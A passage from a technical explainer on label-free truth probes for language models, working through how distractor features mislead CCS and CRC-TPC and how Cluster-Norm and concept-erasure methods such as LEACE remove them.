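| Banana | positive | (3, 1) | (0, 1) |
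| Banana | negative | (3, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Shed | positive | (−3, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Shed | negative | (−3, −1) | (0, −1) |

After whole-set centring, the variance is 9 along e₁ and 1 along e₂. The variance along a direction at an angle φ to e₁ is 9cos²φ + sin²φ = 1 + 8cos²φ, which is greatest at φ = 0, so the top principal component is e₁. CRC-TPC therefore puts all the "Banana" questions in one class and all the "Shed" questions in the other, and gets half of the reviews right.

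We now centre each word group separately. In the "Banana" group, z is always 1, so the average pair difference is s + 3e₁, and subtracting it leaves t·e₂. In the "Shed" group, the average is s − 3e₁, and subtracting it also leaves t·e₂. The variance is now 0 along e₁ and 1 along e₂, so the top component is the truth direction, e₂, and CRC-TPC classifies every review correctly.

Centring within the groups removes the combination because z is constant within each group, and it preserves truth because t varies there. If every "Banana" review were favourable and every "Shed" review unfavourable, centring would remove truth too.

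Laurito and colleagues derive a more general version, in which the two words need not have equal and opposite effects. Let Δ₁ be the contribution of one word's combination to the pair difference, and Δ₂ that of the other. Each word appears in half of the pairs, so whole-set centring subtracts the average, (Δ₁ + Δ₂)/2. This leaves (Δ₁ − Δ₂)/2 in pairs with the first word and (Δ₂ − Δ₁)/2 in the others. If Δ₁ = 4e₁ and Δ₂ = −2e₁, centring subtracts e₁ and leaves 3e₁ and −3e₁.

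The problem can therefore arise even if the model doesn't calculate an XOR. The answer word only has to leave a slightly different trace in the activations when a different word follows it. Let s = 20e₀, where e₀ is orthogonal to e₁ and e₂. Apart from truth, the pair difference is then 20e₀ + 3e₁ with "Banana" and 20e₀ − 3e₁ with "Shed". These two vectors are almost parallel, with a cosine similarity of (400 − 9)/(400 + 9) ≈ 0.96. Whole-set centring removes the shared 20e₀ and leaves the small parts that differ, which point in opposite directions.

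Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, which the example leaves out, does not generally make e₁ and e₂ equally strong. It would if each had a coordinate to itself and nothing else varied along those coordinates, but features usually spread over many coordinates. Suppose two coordinates each hold an equal share of e₁ and e₂, so that e₁ points along (1, 1) and e₂ along (1, −1). Both coordinates then have the same standard deviation, so dividing by it leaves the variances along e₁ and e₂ in a ratio of 9 to 1.

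### Cluster-Norm, step by step

In the worked example, the researcher knows which questions contain "Banana". Subtracting each word group's mean is then a simple form of concept erasure. Cluster-wise normalization, which Laurito and colleagues call Cluster-Norm, tries to find suitable groups without this knowledge. It consists of the following steps:

1. Run both versions of every training question through the model, and record x⁺ and x⁻ at the last token in one layer. For Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, Laurito and colleagues mainly used layer 24, three quarters of the way through, because preliminary tests had given better accuracy between the middle and the 90% mark.
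2. Compute the pair mean, (x⁺ + x⁻)/2, for each question.
3. Sort the pair means into clusters with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense groups of points. Both versions of a question go into the cluster of their pair mean.
4. In each cluster c, compute the mean μ_c⁺ and the standard deviation sd_c⁺ of the positive activations, coordinate by coordinate. Do the same for the negative activations to get μ_c⁻ and sd_c⁻.
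5. Standardize each activation with the values for its own cluster and its own answer:

   x̃⁺ = (x⁺ − μ_c⁺) / sd_c⁺  and  x̃⁻ = (x⁻ − μ_c⁻) / sd_c⁻

6. Train a probe on the normalized activations with CCS, or apply CRC-TPC to their pair differences.

None of these steps uses labels for truth or for the distractor. The only change from the original procedure is that the means and standard deviations come from a cluster of similar questions rather than the whole dataset. With film reviews and random words on Mistral-7B, this change raised the average accuracy of CCS from 53% to 77%.

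Keeping the positive and negative activations apart in step 4 matters. In the "Banana" group of the worked example, the positive versions contain 1.5e₁ and the negative versions contain −1.5e₁. Their joint mean along e₁ is zero, so subtracting it would leave both the combination and the answer word's contribution, s, untouched.

### How HDBSCAN forms the clusters

HDBSCAN (hierarchical density-based spatial clustering of applications with noise) starts with all the points linked together and gradually lowers the maximum link length. As links break, isolated points drop off, and sometimes a group breaks in two. The algorithm treats this as a real split only if each part has a minimum number of points, which Laurito and colleagues set to five. It keeps the groups that hold together over the widest range of link lengths.

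To get the lengths, Laurito and colleagues start from Euclidean (straight-line) distances. HDBSCAN then increases the distances around points that have few close neighbours, so that a thin trail of stray points cannot join two dense groups.

With a minimum cluster size of five, HDBSCAN groups the numbers 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 9.0, 9.1, 9.2, 9.3, 9.4 and 30 into two clusters and labels 30 as noise. As the permitted link length falls, 30 separates first. The rest then split into a group near 1 and a group near 9. Both count as clusters because each has five members, and neither can split again because no part would have five points.

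Laurito and colleagues prefer HDBSCAN to methods such as k-means because the researcher does not have to choose the number of clusters beforehand, which matters when the distractors are unknown. HDBSCAN might find two clusters that match "Banana" and "Shed", or it might divide the "Banana" reviews further by subject. In the worked example, extra clusters do no harm if each has only one added word and an even mix of correct answers, because the average pair difference in each cluster is still s + 3z·e₁, with z constant within the cluster.

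### What happens to the pairs left over?

Normalizing a training pair requires the mean and standard deviation of its cluster, but a pair that HDBSCAN labels as noise has no cluster. Laurito and colleagues do not specify in the paper how they handle such pairs.

One could drop unclustered examples from training, assign each to the nearest cluster, or normalize them together as if they formed their own cluster. Dropping them is the safest way to remove the distractor, but it shrinks the training set and may favour typical questions over unusual ones. Assigning each example to the nearest cluster works if that cluster has the same added word.

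Treating the unclustered pairs as one cluster can bring the distractor back. Suppose a share r of the pairs is unclustered, with both words and both correct answers equally common among them. Centring these pairs together leaves 3z·e₁ + t·e₂, as whole-set centring did, while the clustered pairs have only t·e₂. Over all the pairs, the variance is 9r along e₁ and 1 along e₂, so the distractor has more variance than truth when r is greater than 1/9. If HDBSCAN labelled 12% of the pairs as noise, CRC-TPC would pick out the added word again. A replication would therefore need to report the share of unclustered pairs and how it treated them.

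### Why cluster the pair means?

Clustering the positive activations or the pair differences instead could remove the truth feature along with the distractor. In the worked example, both contain t·e₂, so a clustering algorithm might find four groups, one for each combination of added word and correct answer. All pairs in such a group have the same pair difference, s + 3z·e₁ + t·e₂, so subtracting the group's average would reduce every difference to zero.

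The pair mean avoids this because averaging the two versions cancels everything that reverses with the answer word, which includes the answer word itself, its combination with the added word, and truth. The result is q + z·u, which still contains the added word. The pair mean therefore shows which questions share a distractor, although the damage the distractor does is in the pair difference.

This explains how clusters based on u can remove a feature along e₁, even if the two directions are unrelated. The clustering only has to group the "Banana" questions together, and subtracting the separate positive and negative means within each cluster then removes the feature. The added word must therefore change the pair means enough to shape the clusters. If differences in q are much larger, the clusters may follow the subject or style of the reviews and mix the two added words, and normalizing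 within such a cluster would leave the distractor in place.

The argument also holds only if the pair mean contains no information about the correct answer. Laurito and colleagues say that this seems to be true in practice but may need further study. Shah's point is a reason it could be false, since a review's sentiment, like an added word, is present in both versions of the question.

### Combinations with truth stay in

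Cluster-Norm removes combinations of a distractor with the answer word but leaves combinations of a distractor with truth in the pair differences. Laurito and colleagues include both kinds in their derivation. They do not try to normalize out the combinations with truth, which they regard as related to knowledge.

In the worked example, such a combination adds a term like 2zt·e₃ to the pair difference, where e₃ is at right angles to e₁ and e₂. Within the "Banana" group, z = 1 and the term is 2t·e₃. It averages to zero because t does, so centring has no effect on it. The same holds for the "Shed" group, where the term is −2t·e₃. The pair differences after centring within word groups are then as follows:

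| Added word | Correct answer | Along e₂ | Along e₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | positive | 1 | 2 |
| Banana | negative | −1 | −2 |
| Shed | positive | 1 | −2 |
| Shed | negative | −1 | 2 |

The variance is 1 along e₂ and 4 along e₃, so the top component is e₃. Within either word group, this direction perfectly separates the reviews by their correct answer. But its sign flips between the groups, so a single probe that classifies every "Banana" review correctly will misclassify every "Shed" review. Its overall accuracy is 50%, even though the clusters were perfect. If the term were 0.5zt·e₃, the variance along e₃ would be 0.25, and the top component would be e₂, the truth direction.

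Marks at first suspected that the "Banana" probes had learned a combination of this kind, but then noticed that it would not produce the published results. A probe along e₃ predicts whether z and t match, so it does no better than guessing at identifying either the added word or truth, whereas the "Banana" probes identified the added word. That counts against this combination being the strongest one in that experiment. However, Marks also found that probes could detect the XOR of "not" with truth, which suggests that models do represent such combinations.

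### Why the test set gets whole-set normalization

Laurito and colleagues train on 70% of the pairs and test on the remaining 30%. They apply Cluster-Norm only to the training set. For testing, they use whole-set normalization, as Burns and colleagues did.

They want the probe to work on questions unlike those it was trained on. A pair from another dataset may not belong to any of the training clusters, so there would be no suitable mean to subtract. They also want the probe to correspond to a feature of the model's ordinary activations, not one that exists only after special processing. Using the original test procedure also makes their results comparable with earlier ones.

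This choice makes the test stricter because the distractor is still present in the test data. In the worked example, each test pair has the difference 3z·e₁ + t·e₂. If the trained probe lies along e₂, its score is t and every prediction is right. The large term 3z·e₁ has no effect because it is orthogonal to the probe. High test accuracy therefore means that Cluster-Norm changed which direction the probe learned.

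However, the probe must be fairly close to that direction. If its weights are θ₁ along e₁ and θ₂ along e₂, its score is 3zθ₁ + tθ₂. The sign is right in all four cases only if θ₂ is positive and more than three times |θ₁|, so the probe must be within about 18 degrees of e₂. CRC-TPC meets this condition in the worked example because its top component has no part along e₁.

Clustering works less well with CCS. After centring within word groups, the training activations do not vary along e₁, so the loss does not depend on θ₁, and θ₁ keeps its random initial value. This is harmless if training makes θ₂ large enough, but it can cause errors on test pairs, where the added word does vary along e₁. Scaling also differs between training and testing, since training divides each coordinate by its standard deviation within a cluster and testing divides it by its standard deviation over the whole test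 set.

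## How much accuracy does cluster-wise normalization recover?

In tests by Laurito and colleagues, Cluster-Norm closed well over half of the gap between label-free and supervised probes in three of four cases, and almost none of it in the fourth. Canavan and colleagues later tried the method on mathematics problems and found no appreciable gain.

### Film reviews on Mistral-7B

Laurito and colleagues reused two distractors from Farquhar and colleagues: the random words at the end of film-review prompts, and Alice's randomly chosen opinion. They fitted 50 probes in each experiment and tested them on held-out reviews that still contained the distractor.

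| Distractor | Method | Whole-set normalization | Cluster-Norm | Logistic regression with labels | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% | 59% |
| Random words | CRC-TPC | 51% | 81% | 94% | 70% |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% | 72% |
| Alice's opinion | CRC-TPC | 68% | 69% | 85% | 6% |

The last column is the gain from Cluster-Norm as a fraction of the original gap to logistic regression. For CCS with random words, this is (77 − 53)/(94 − 53) = 24/41, or 59%. The 6% in the last row comes from a one-point difference between two rounded figures, so the real gain could be anything from zero to two points.

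With random words and whole-set normalization, all the CCS probes on Mistral-7B were near chance at classifying sentiment but good at telling the two words apart. On Chinchilla, only some random seeds had led to probes that identified the word.

Laurito and colleagues also plotted the normalized pair differences along their top principal components. The first component separates the reviews by random word after whole-set normalization, but by sentiment after Cluster-Norm. This change corresponds to the switch from e₁ to e₂ in the worked example, and it is more direct evidence than the accuracies for their account of why the method works.

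In the worked example, perfect clusters restore full accuracy, but in the random-word experiment the probes stayed 13 to 17 points below the ceiling. Some of that gap may be unrelated to the random words, since CCS averaged 12.5 points below the ceiling in the original study by Burns and colleagues, which had no planted distractor. The rest could come from clusters that mix the two words, or from combinations of the words with truth, which Cluster-Norm doesn't remove.

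An average over 50 probes can also hide large differences between them. If 61% of the CCS probes reached the ceiling of 94% and the others performed at chance, the average would be 77%, the same as if every probe scored 77%. The difference matters to someone without labels, who has to choose one probe and cannot check its accuracy.

When asked directly, with no random word in the prompt, Mistral-7B classified 86% of the reviews correctly, which is better than either label-free method achieved with Cluster-Norm. There is no matching figure for prompts with the random word, because the word comes after the answer, which the model would have to supply itself.

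With Alice's opinion included, CCS with Cluster-Norm reached 77% accuracy, while the model's own accuracy fell to 59%, from 68% without her opinion.

### What did Cluster-Norm remove in the Alice experiment?

Laurito and colleagues attribute the gain for CCS to the removal of Alice's opinion, but some of their other results make this less certain. A probe that had learned her opinion would classify about half the reviews correctly, because she agrees with the true sentiment half the time. CRC-TPC scored 68% with whole-set normalization, so its top component cannot have followed her opinion alone. If her opinion wasn't the main obstacle for CRC-TPC, removing it would change little, which fits its one-point gain.

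The CCS results are harder to interpret. With whole-set normalization, most probes were near chance at classifying sentiment, yet Laurito and colleagues write that Alice's opinion influenced only a few probes on Mistral-7B. If both are right, most of the failed probes learned something other than sentiment or her opinion.

Cluster-Norm may therefore have removed a distractor that nobody added on purpose. Reviews also differ in genre, length and style. If one of these features combines with the answer word as "Banana" does, normalizing within clusters of similar reviews would remove that combination too. Consistent with this, Cluster-Norm tended to improve label-free probes in several models even on prompts that did not mention Alice's opinion, though by less than on prompts that did.

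### Five other models

Laurito and colleagues repeated both experiments on Gemma-7B, Llama-3-8B, Phi-2, Phi-3 and Pythia-6.9B. They took activations from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each model, and from the last layer.

With random words, Cluster-Norm improved the label-free methods' average accuracy across all six models, including Mistral-7B, at each of the four depths. It also usually helped in individual models. The result on Mistral-7B is therefore unlikely to be due to a lucky choice of model or layer.

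The average gain was smaller with Alice's opinion. CCS did better with Cluster-Norm at a quarter and three quarters of the model's depth and in the last layer, but Laurito and colleagues do not claim a consistent advantage halfway through the model. The gain was smaller partly because there was less accuracy to recover. Alice's opinion often distracted probes that used whole-set normalization, but less severely than Farquhar and colleagues had reported.

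Phi-2 was an exception in the Alice experiment, where its probes did worse with Cluster-Norm than with whole-set normalization. Laurito and colleagues suggest that Phi-2 may be less capable than the other models, but its own answers do not fit that explanation well. When the prompt left out Alice's opinion, Phi-2 classified 54% of the reviews correctly, compared with 51% for Gemma-7B and 50% for Pythia-6.9B. With the prompt from the random-word experiment, also without the distractor, Phi-2 classified 84% correctly, while the other two models each got 51%.

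A model's own answers also depend on how well it handles the prompt's format, so they measure its capability imperfectly. Still, Gemma-7B and Pythia-6.9B did no better than guessing with either prompt, and Laurito and colleagues do not report that Cluster-Norm harmed the probes trained on these models. The reason for the exception is unknown.

### Alice's unstated opinion

Laurito and colleagues also tried to repeat the experiment in which Alice avoids saying "company" but states no opinion on the text being classified. In the original experiment on Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes predicted Alice's implied opinion.

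On Mistral-7B, no probe followed Alice. With whole-set normalization, most CCS probes identified the correct topic, including for companies. A few were near chance, but none came close to the 0% on companies expected of a probe that followed Alice. CRC-TPC was 100% accurate on both companies and other topics. The effect did not reproduce on Llama-3-8B or Phi-2 either.

Since whole-set normalization already worked, this experiment could not show whether Cluster-Norm helps. Laurito and colleagues think model size most likely explains the different result, since Chinchilla has ten times as many parameters as Mistral-7B. In their plots, the correct choice lies along the first principal component, and Alice's bias is not salient.

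The models' own answers complicate this explanation:

| Model | Companies, ordinary prompt | Companies, biased Alice | Other topics, ordinary prompt | Other topics, biased Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 39% | 98% | 62% |
| Llama-3-8B | 97% | 17% | 98% | 53% |
| Phi-2 | 98% | 39% | 94% | 90% |

All three models picked up Alice's habit and often gave her wrong answer, which is a reasonable continuation because the prompt asks what Alice says. So the smaller models represent her bias in some form, at least by the time they produce an answer. The size explanation can still hold if it refers only to the strength of her bias in the pair differences at the probed layer. Alternatively, the models may compute her answer in later layers than the one Laurito and colleagues used for Mistral-7B.

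CRC-TPC found the correct topic for every company on Mistral-7B without using clusters, while the model itself gave the correct topic for only 39% of them. This is an encouraging result for label-free probing.

### Changing the wording of the prompt

Cluster-Norm can only remove a feature that differs between groups of questions. It therefore can't remove the effect of a prompt template's wording, which is the same for every question but still affects what a probe learns.

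Farquhar and colleagues tested three prompts on Chinchilla with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Accuracy was poor with a plain prompt. It was better with the two prompts that began with instructions to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths, one of which also attributed the answers to a "Professor Smith".

When Laurito and colleagues repeated this test on smaller models, the accuracy of the probes varied so much that they drew no conclusion. They also judged many of the TruthfulQA questions to be ambiguous. They therefore turned to CommonClaim, a dataset of claims that also includes many common misconceptions, and obtained these results on Mistral-7B:

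| Method | Plain | Literal instructions | Instructions to Professor Smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with labels | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| CRC-TPC, whole-set normalization | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| CRC-TPC, Cluster-Norm | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| CCS, whole-set normalization | 66% | 73% | 76% |
| CCS, Cluster-Norm | 65% | 74% | 76% |

The instructions raised CRC-TPC's accuracy by 13 points and CCS's by 7 to 11 points. Cluster-Norm changed no accuracy by more than a point.

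An instruction that appears in every prompt makes the same average contribution to every pair difference. Whole-set normalization already subtracts that average, so clustering cannot remove the wording itself. Only the instruction's effect on other features remains. For example, it may make truth stronger relative to competing features.

Laurito and colleagues conclude that the wording changed the knowledge feature itself and that there was no distractor to remove here. They connect this to the problem of separating what a model knows from what a character it simulates would know, which Cluster-Norm does not address.

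Under the plain prompt, some other feature may instead have had more variance than truth without dividing the questions into clusters. Cluster-Norm cannot detect a distractor of that kind. Logistic regression reached 81% with all three wordings, so information about truth was about as accessible to a linear probe under the plain prompt as under the other two, yet the top component reached only 66% there.

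A researcher without labels would have trouble choosing a prompt, and the model's own accuracy would not help. Mistral-7B answered 72% of the questions correctly with the plain wording, 71% with the literal instructions and 65% with the Professor Smith prompt, yet the Professor Smith prompt gave the best or joint-best results for the probes.

### An independent test on mathematics problems

In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues published what seems to be the only independent test of Cluster-Norm so far. They used Llama 3.1 8B and their version of the GSM8K problems in which a professor agrees with a randomly chosen solution.

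The prompt gave the problem, then "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is" followed by the number from the chosen solution. Next came both solutions and the claim that Response 1 was more correct than Response 2. One version of the contrast pair ended in "True" and the other in "False".

The professor distraction was the natural choice for testing Cluster-Norm because it had lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 points. Extra punctuation and changes of tense had lowered accuracy only slightly, so there was little to recover.

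Canavan and colleagues found that Cluster-Norm did not appreciably improve accuracy over whole-set normalization for either CCS or CRC-TPC. They reported this in an appendix and did not run Cluster-Norm on their other datasets.

This test covers only one model, one dataset and one distractor. It does not cast doubt on the film-review results, which Laurito and colleagues found in several models and published at a peer-reviewed conference. But the professor, much like Alice, is a character whose opinion is unrelated to the right answer. If Cluster-Norm fails here, a user cannot assume it will work on a new dataset.

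### Possible reasons for the disagreement

The two studies differ in several ways that could affect the clusters:

| | Laurito and colleagues | Canavan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Mistral-7B and five others | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Question | Is the review positive or negative? | Is Response 1 more correct than Response 2? |
| Distractor | A random word or Alice's opinion | A professor's numerical answer |
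| How the text expresses it | One of two words | A number that depends on the problem |
| Where it appears | At the last token, or shortly before the answer | Before both solutions |
| Layer | Mainly three quarters of the way through | The best layer for CCS on the unmodified problems |

The choice of model probably doesn't explain much, since Laurito and colleagues included Llama-3-8B, which is closely related to Llama 3.1 8B. The following explanations are hypotheses that neither study tested.

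**The content of the problems may dominate the pair means.** In the worked example, the pair mean is q + z·u, where q is the rest of the question and z·u is the added word's contribution. HDBSCAN starts from the distances between these means. The squared distance between two means is |q − q′|² if the questions have the same added word, and on average 4|u|² larger if the words differ.

Suppose u has length 1. If the average of |q − q′|² is 2, the squared distances average 2 within a word group and 6 between groups, which is a clear difference. If the average is 200, the squared distances average 200 and 204, and the clusters will probably follow the content of the questions.

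The random words had a large advantage because Laurito and colleagues read the activations at the last token, which was the random word itself, so it probably contributed a lot to the pair mean. In the mathematics prompts, by contrast, two full solutions separate the professor's sentence from the last token, and each problem has its own story and numbers. This hypothesis also fits the smaller average gain with Alice, whose opinion appears before the last token.

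**The professor's opinion may not split the prompts into two groups of similar texts.** Alice always says either "positive" or "negative", so all the prompts in one group share a word. The professor's number changes from problem to problem, so assigning a prompt to the right group requires checking whether that number matches Response 1 or Response 2.

The model may make this comparison, but the result affects the pair mean only if it is present in both versions of the contrast pair. If the model only represents whether the appended "True" or "False" agrees with the professor, this feature has opposite values in the two versions. It would then cancel out of the pair mean but could still mislead the probe.

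**The clusters may not have separated the distractor groups well enough.** Suppose a share π of each cluster's questions comes from one distractor group and the rest from the other. The average of z in the cluster is then ±(2π − 1), and subtracting it leaves a variance of 1 − (2π − 1)² = 4π(1 − π). In the worked example, the distractor has a strength of 3, so its remaining variance along e₁ is 36π(1 − π), while the variance of truth is still 1.

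| Share of the cluster from one group | Remaining distractor variance | What CRC-TPC learns |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | Distractor |
| 80% | 5.76 | Distractor |
| 90% | 3.24 | Distractor |
| 95% | 1.71 | Distractor |
| 98% | 0.71 | Truth |

CRC-TPC switches from the distractor to truth only when clusters are more than about 97% pure. If the distractor were half as strong, about 87% would be enough. Clusters can therefore match the distractor quite well without improving accuracy, yet making them slightly purer can restore it completely. Two studies with only slightly different clusters could get opposite results.

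**The professor may have changed what the model takes to be true.** Unlike a random word in a film review, a professor's answer to a mathematics problem is normally evidence of the correct answer, so the model may lean towards the solution he endorses. In that case, the distractor makes the truth feature itself less accurate, as well as adding a separate direction to the activations, and normalization cannot restore the lost accuracy.

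This idea has some support. Most methods lost accuracy, including some that only prompt the model for an answer. The ceiling was also lower in the Alice experiment. With the same model and collection of reviews, logistic regression scored 85% when the prompts included Alice's opinion and 94% when they included random words, although the two prompts also differed in other ways.

One experiment could separate this last explanation from the other three. The researcher would group the mathematics problems by which solution the professor endorses, rather than by clustering the pair means, and normalize each group separately. If accuracy recovered, HDBSCAN's clusters were the problem. If it did not, the professor must affect the activations in a way that subtracting group means cannot remove, such as an effect that depends on whether the endorsed solution is true. Canavan and colleagues chose the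 endorsed solution for every prompt, so the labels needed already exist.

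## How is a known confound projected out?

Cluster-Norm uses clustering to estimate which questions share a distractor. A *known confound* is a distractor that the researcher can label for every example, such as the professor's endorsement. With these labels, the researcher can edit the activations more directly, by finding the direction along which the confound changes them and removing it. The edit achieves *concept erasure* if no linear classifier can then predict the confound's label from the activations.

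### Subtracting the difference of group means

Let z = 1 for examples with one value of the confound, such as "Banana", and z = −1 for those with the other, such as "Shed". Let δ be the mean activation of the first group minus that of the second. The simplest edit subtracts from each activation its component along δ:

x′ = x − (δ·x / δ·δ) δ

Pantea Haghighatkhah and colleagues proposed this edit in 2022 and called it *mean projection*. It maps δ, the difference between the group means, to zero, which makes the means equal.

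Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that erasure requires only that the groups have equal mean activations. The average of a linear score over a group is the score of the group's average activation, so equal means give both groups the same average score. Because the usual training losses are convex, replacing every score in a group with the group's average cannot raise the average loss. Therefore, no linear classifier for z can do better than one that gives every example the same score. Conversely, if the means differ, some linear classifier does better.

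The proof that mean projection removes the confound assumes nothing about correlations between features, but these correlations make the edit larger than necessary. Belrose and colleagues illustrate this with four points in which x₁ is 1 or −1 regardless of z, and x₂ = x₁ + z. The group means are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so mean projection sets the second coordinate to zero. The table compares this with two other edits.

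| z | Original point | Mean projection | LEACE | Removing a probe's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| −1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) | (−0.5, −0.5) |
| −1 | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) | (−1.5, −1.5) |

After either of the first two edits, each point with z = 1 coincides with a point with z = −1, so the points no longer contain any information about z. But mean projection moves the points by an average squared distance of 2, while LEACE moves them by only 1.

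### Removing a probe's direction

The last column shows an edit that leaves the confound readable. A linear probe trained to predict z in this example learns the direction (−1, 1), because z = x₂ − x₁ exactly. After that direction is removed, the group means still differ, at (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5). A new probe that predicts z = 1 only when the first coordinate is above 1 gets three of the four points right.

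Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, removes what remains by repeating the projection. It trains a probe for the confound, removes the probe's direction, trains another probe on the result, and so on. In the example, the second round removes the direction (1, 1) and puts all four points at the origin. This removes the confound, but it also removes x₁, which was unrelated to the confound.

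The same thing happens on a larger scale in real models. Belrose and colleagues tried to erase each word's part of speech, which had 18 categories, from the activations of BERT, an older language model with 768 coordinates per layer. LEACE needed to remove only 17 dimensions. INLP had removed 360 after 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one.

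### How LEACE works

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is an affine edit, x′ = Px + b, where P is a matrix and b a constant vector. Belrose and colleagues show that an affine edit erases z if and only if P maps the covariance between x and z to zero. For a yes/no label, this covariance is a multiple of δ, so the condition is Pδ = 0.

This condition determines which direction must vanish, but not where the points should land. LEACE picks the landing place that keeps the average squared distance between x and x′ as small as possible:

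r(x) = x − W⁺ Π W (x − μ)

Here μ is the mean of the activations. The matrix W "whitens" them, meaning it rescales and rotates them so that they have variance 1 in every direction. Π projects perpendicularly onto the whitened direction Wδ, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. The formula therefore subtracts only the part of each activation that accounts for its correlation with z.

For a yes/no label and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, the formula reduces to

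r(x) = x − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ

Like mean projection, LEACE moves every activation x along δ. Mean projection sets the distance using the component of x along δ, while LEACE uses a score along Σ⁻¹δ, the direction that linear discriminant analysis, a standard supervised method, would use to predict z. In the four-point example, that score is x₂ − x₁, which equals z, so LEACE subtracts z from the second coordinate and leaves (x₁, x₁).

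The proof that no affine edit is smaller treats each coordinate separately. The best replacement for a coordinate is the linear function of the activation that is uncorrelated with z and closest to the original coordinate. For x₂ = x₁ + z, that function is x₁. It is the coordinate's perpendicular projection in a space where covariance serves as the dot product, and whitening turns this into an ordinary projection. Because each coordinate has its own best replacement, the result does not depend on how the distance weights the coordinates.

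A smaller edit can do much less damage to a working model. Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from every layer of LLaMA-7B and measured how well the model then predicted text, in bits per byte (lower is better). The score rose from 0.69 to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL, an older method that, for yes/no labels, is the same as mean projection. Erasing random directions left it at 0.69. The adjustment for correlations may not explain the whole difference between the two methods, because SAL also lacks LEACE's constant term b.

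### What the guarantee covers

Erasure is exact only on the data used to fit the edit, so the group means may differ slightly on new questions. Nonlinear classifiers may still recover the label, but that matters less here because CCS and CRC-TPC normally use linear probes.

The guarantee is also limited to classifiers trained to predict z. No linear classifier trained to do so can achieve a lower loss than constant guessing, but CCS and CRC-TPC have other objectives, and the directions they find can still follow z. Suppose that, along some direction, four "Banana" questions score 1, 1, 1 and −3, and four "Shed" questions score −1, −1, −1 and 3. Both groups average zero, yet the sign of the score identifies the word in six of the eight cases. He, Li and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* about AUROC, which can also differ from 0.5 when the group means are equal.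 The problem disappears if the two groups' scores also have the same spread and shape.

### Which activations should the confound be erased from?

With contrast pairs, a researcher can erase the added word from all the activations pooled together or from the pair differences. The choice matters more than the choice between mean projection and LEACE. Neither the following derivation nor the one after it comes from a published paper. Both are worked out here by applying the published formulas to the film-review example, whose activations have the form

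x± = m + z·g ± ½(s + z·c + t·v)

The plus sign gives the positive version and the minus sign gives the negative one. The term m represents the rest of the question, g the direct effect of the added word, s the answer word, c the combination of the added word with the answer word, and v truth. In the earlier numerical example, g was u, c was 3e₁ and v was e₂. We again assume that z and t are balanced, independent of each other and unrelated to m.

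Pool all the activations and label each one with its added word. In the "Banana" group, half of the activations have the plus sign and half the minus sign, so everything in the brackets averages out. The group mean is m̄ + g, where m̄ is the average of m. For "Shed" it is m̄ − g. The difference is δ = 2g, so any erasing matrix P must satisfy Pg = 0. Applying it to both versions changes the pair difference to

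x′⁺ − x′⁻ = Ps + z·Pc + t·Pv

The edit removes g, which was never in the pair difference, and the harmful term in c remains unless c lies along g. If mean projection removes g, and g is perpendicular to v, the variance of the combination falls from 9 to 9 sin²φ, where φ is the angle between c and g. That is below truth's variance of 1 only if φ is less than about 19.5 degrees. LEACE does not fix this, because it also moves activations only along g. A researcher who checked the edit by training a probe for "Banana" on the pooled activations would find nothing and might wrongly conclude that the distractor had gone.

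Erasure can instead be applied to the pair differences, d = s + z·c + t·v. Their group means are s + c and s − c, so δ = 2c and erasure requires Pc = 0. The projected differences are then Ps + t·Pv, and centring removes the constant Ps, leaving only the truth term t·Pv. This is enough for CRC-TPC, which uses only pair differences.

CCS trains on the two versions separately, so the researcher should fit P on the pair differences and then apply it to each version:

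Px± = Pm + z·Pg ± ½(Ps + t·Pv)

The direct effect of the added word, Pg, remains, but it has the same sign in both versions. Schouten and Bloem show that perfect consistency requires θ·(x⁺ + x⁻) = 0 for every pair. The sum of the two versions contains 2z·Pg, so a probe that responds to this effect has a higher loss.

If each positive version is labeled z and each negative version −z, the label is the XOR of the added word and the answer. The covariance of the pooled activations with this label is ½c, so erasing the label requires the same condition, Pc = 0.

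| Label to erase | Fitted on | Direction removed | Does the harmful combination remain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added word | All activations pooled | g | Yes, unless c lies along g |
| Answer word | All activations pooled | s | Yes, unless c lies along s |
| Added word | Pair differences | c | No |
| Added word XOR answer word | All activations pooled | c | No |

Once fitted, P needs no labels, so it can also remove c from the test questions. This largely avoids the errors that the distractor can cause on those questions after Cluster-Norm.

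LEACE has an advantage over mean projection when truth and the combination are not at right angles. Let c = 3e₁ as before, but let v = 0.6e₁ + 0.8e₂. After centring, the pair differences are as follows:

| Added word | Correct answer | Before erasure | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | positive | (3.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Banana | negative | (2.4, −0.8) | (0, −0.8) | (−0.6, −0.8) |
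| Shed | positive | (−2.4, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Shed | negative | (−3.6, −0.8) | (0, −0.8) | (−0.6, −0.8) |

Both edits remove the added word and leave enough information to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. But mean projection reduces the variance of truth from 1 to 0.64, while LEACE leaves it at 1. If the pair differences also contained a second distractor with a variance of 0.8 in a perpendicular direction, CRC-TPC would pick that distractor after mean projection and truth after LEACE. With noisier activations, LEACE would preserve less of the variance that mean projection removes.

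### Centring within groups is also an erasure

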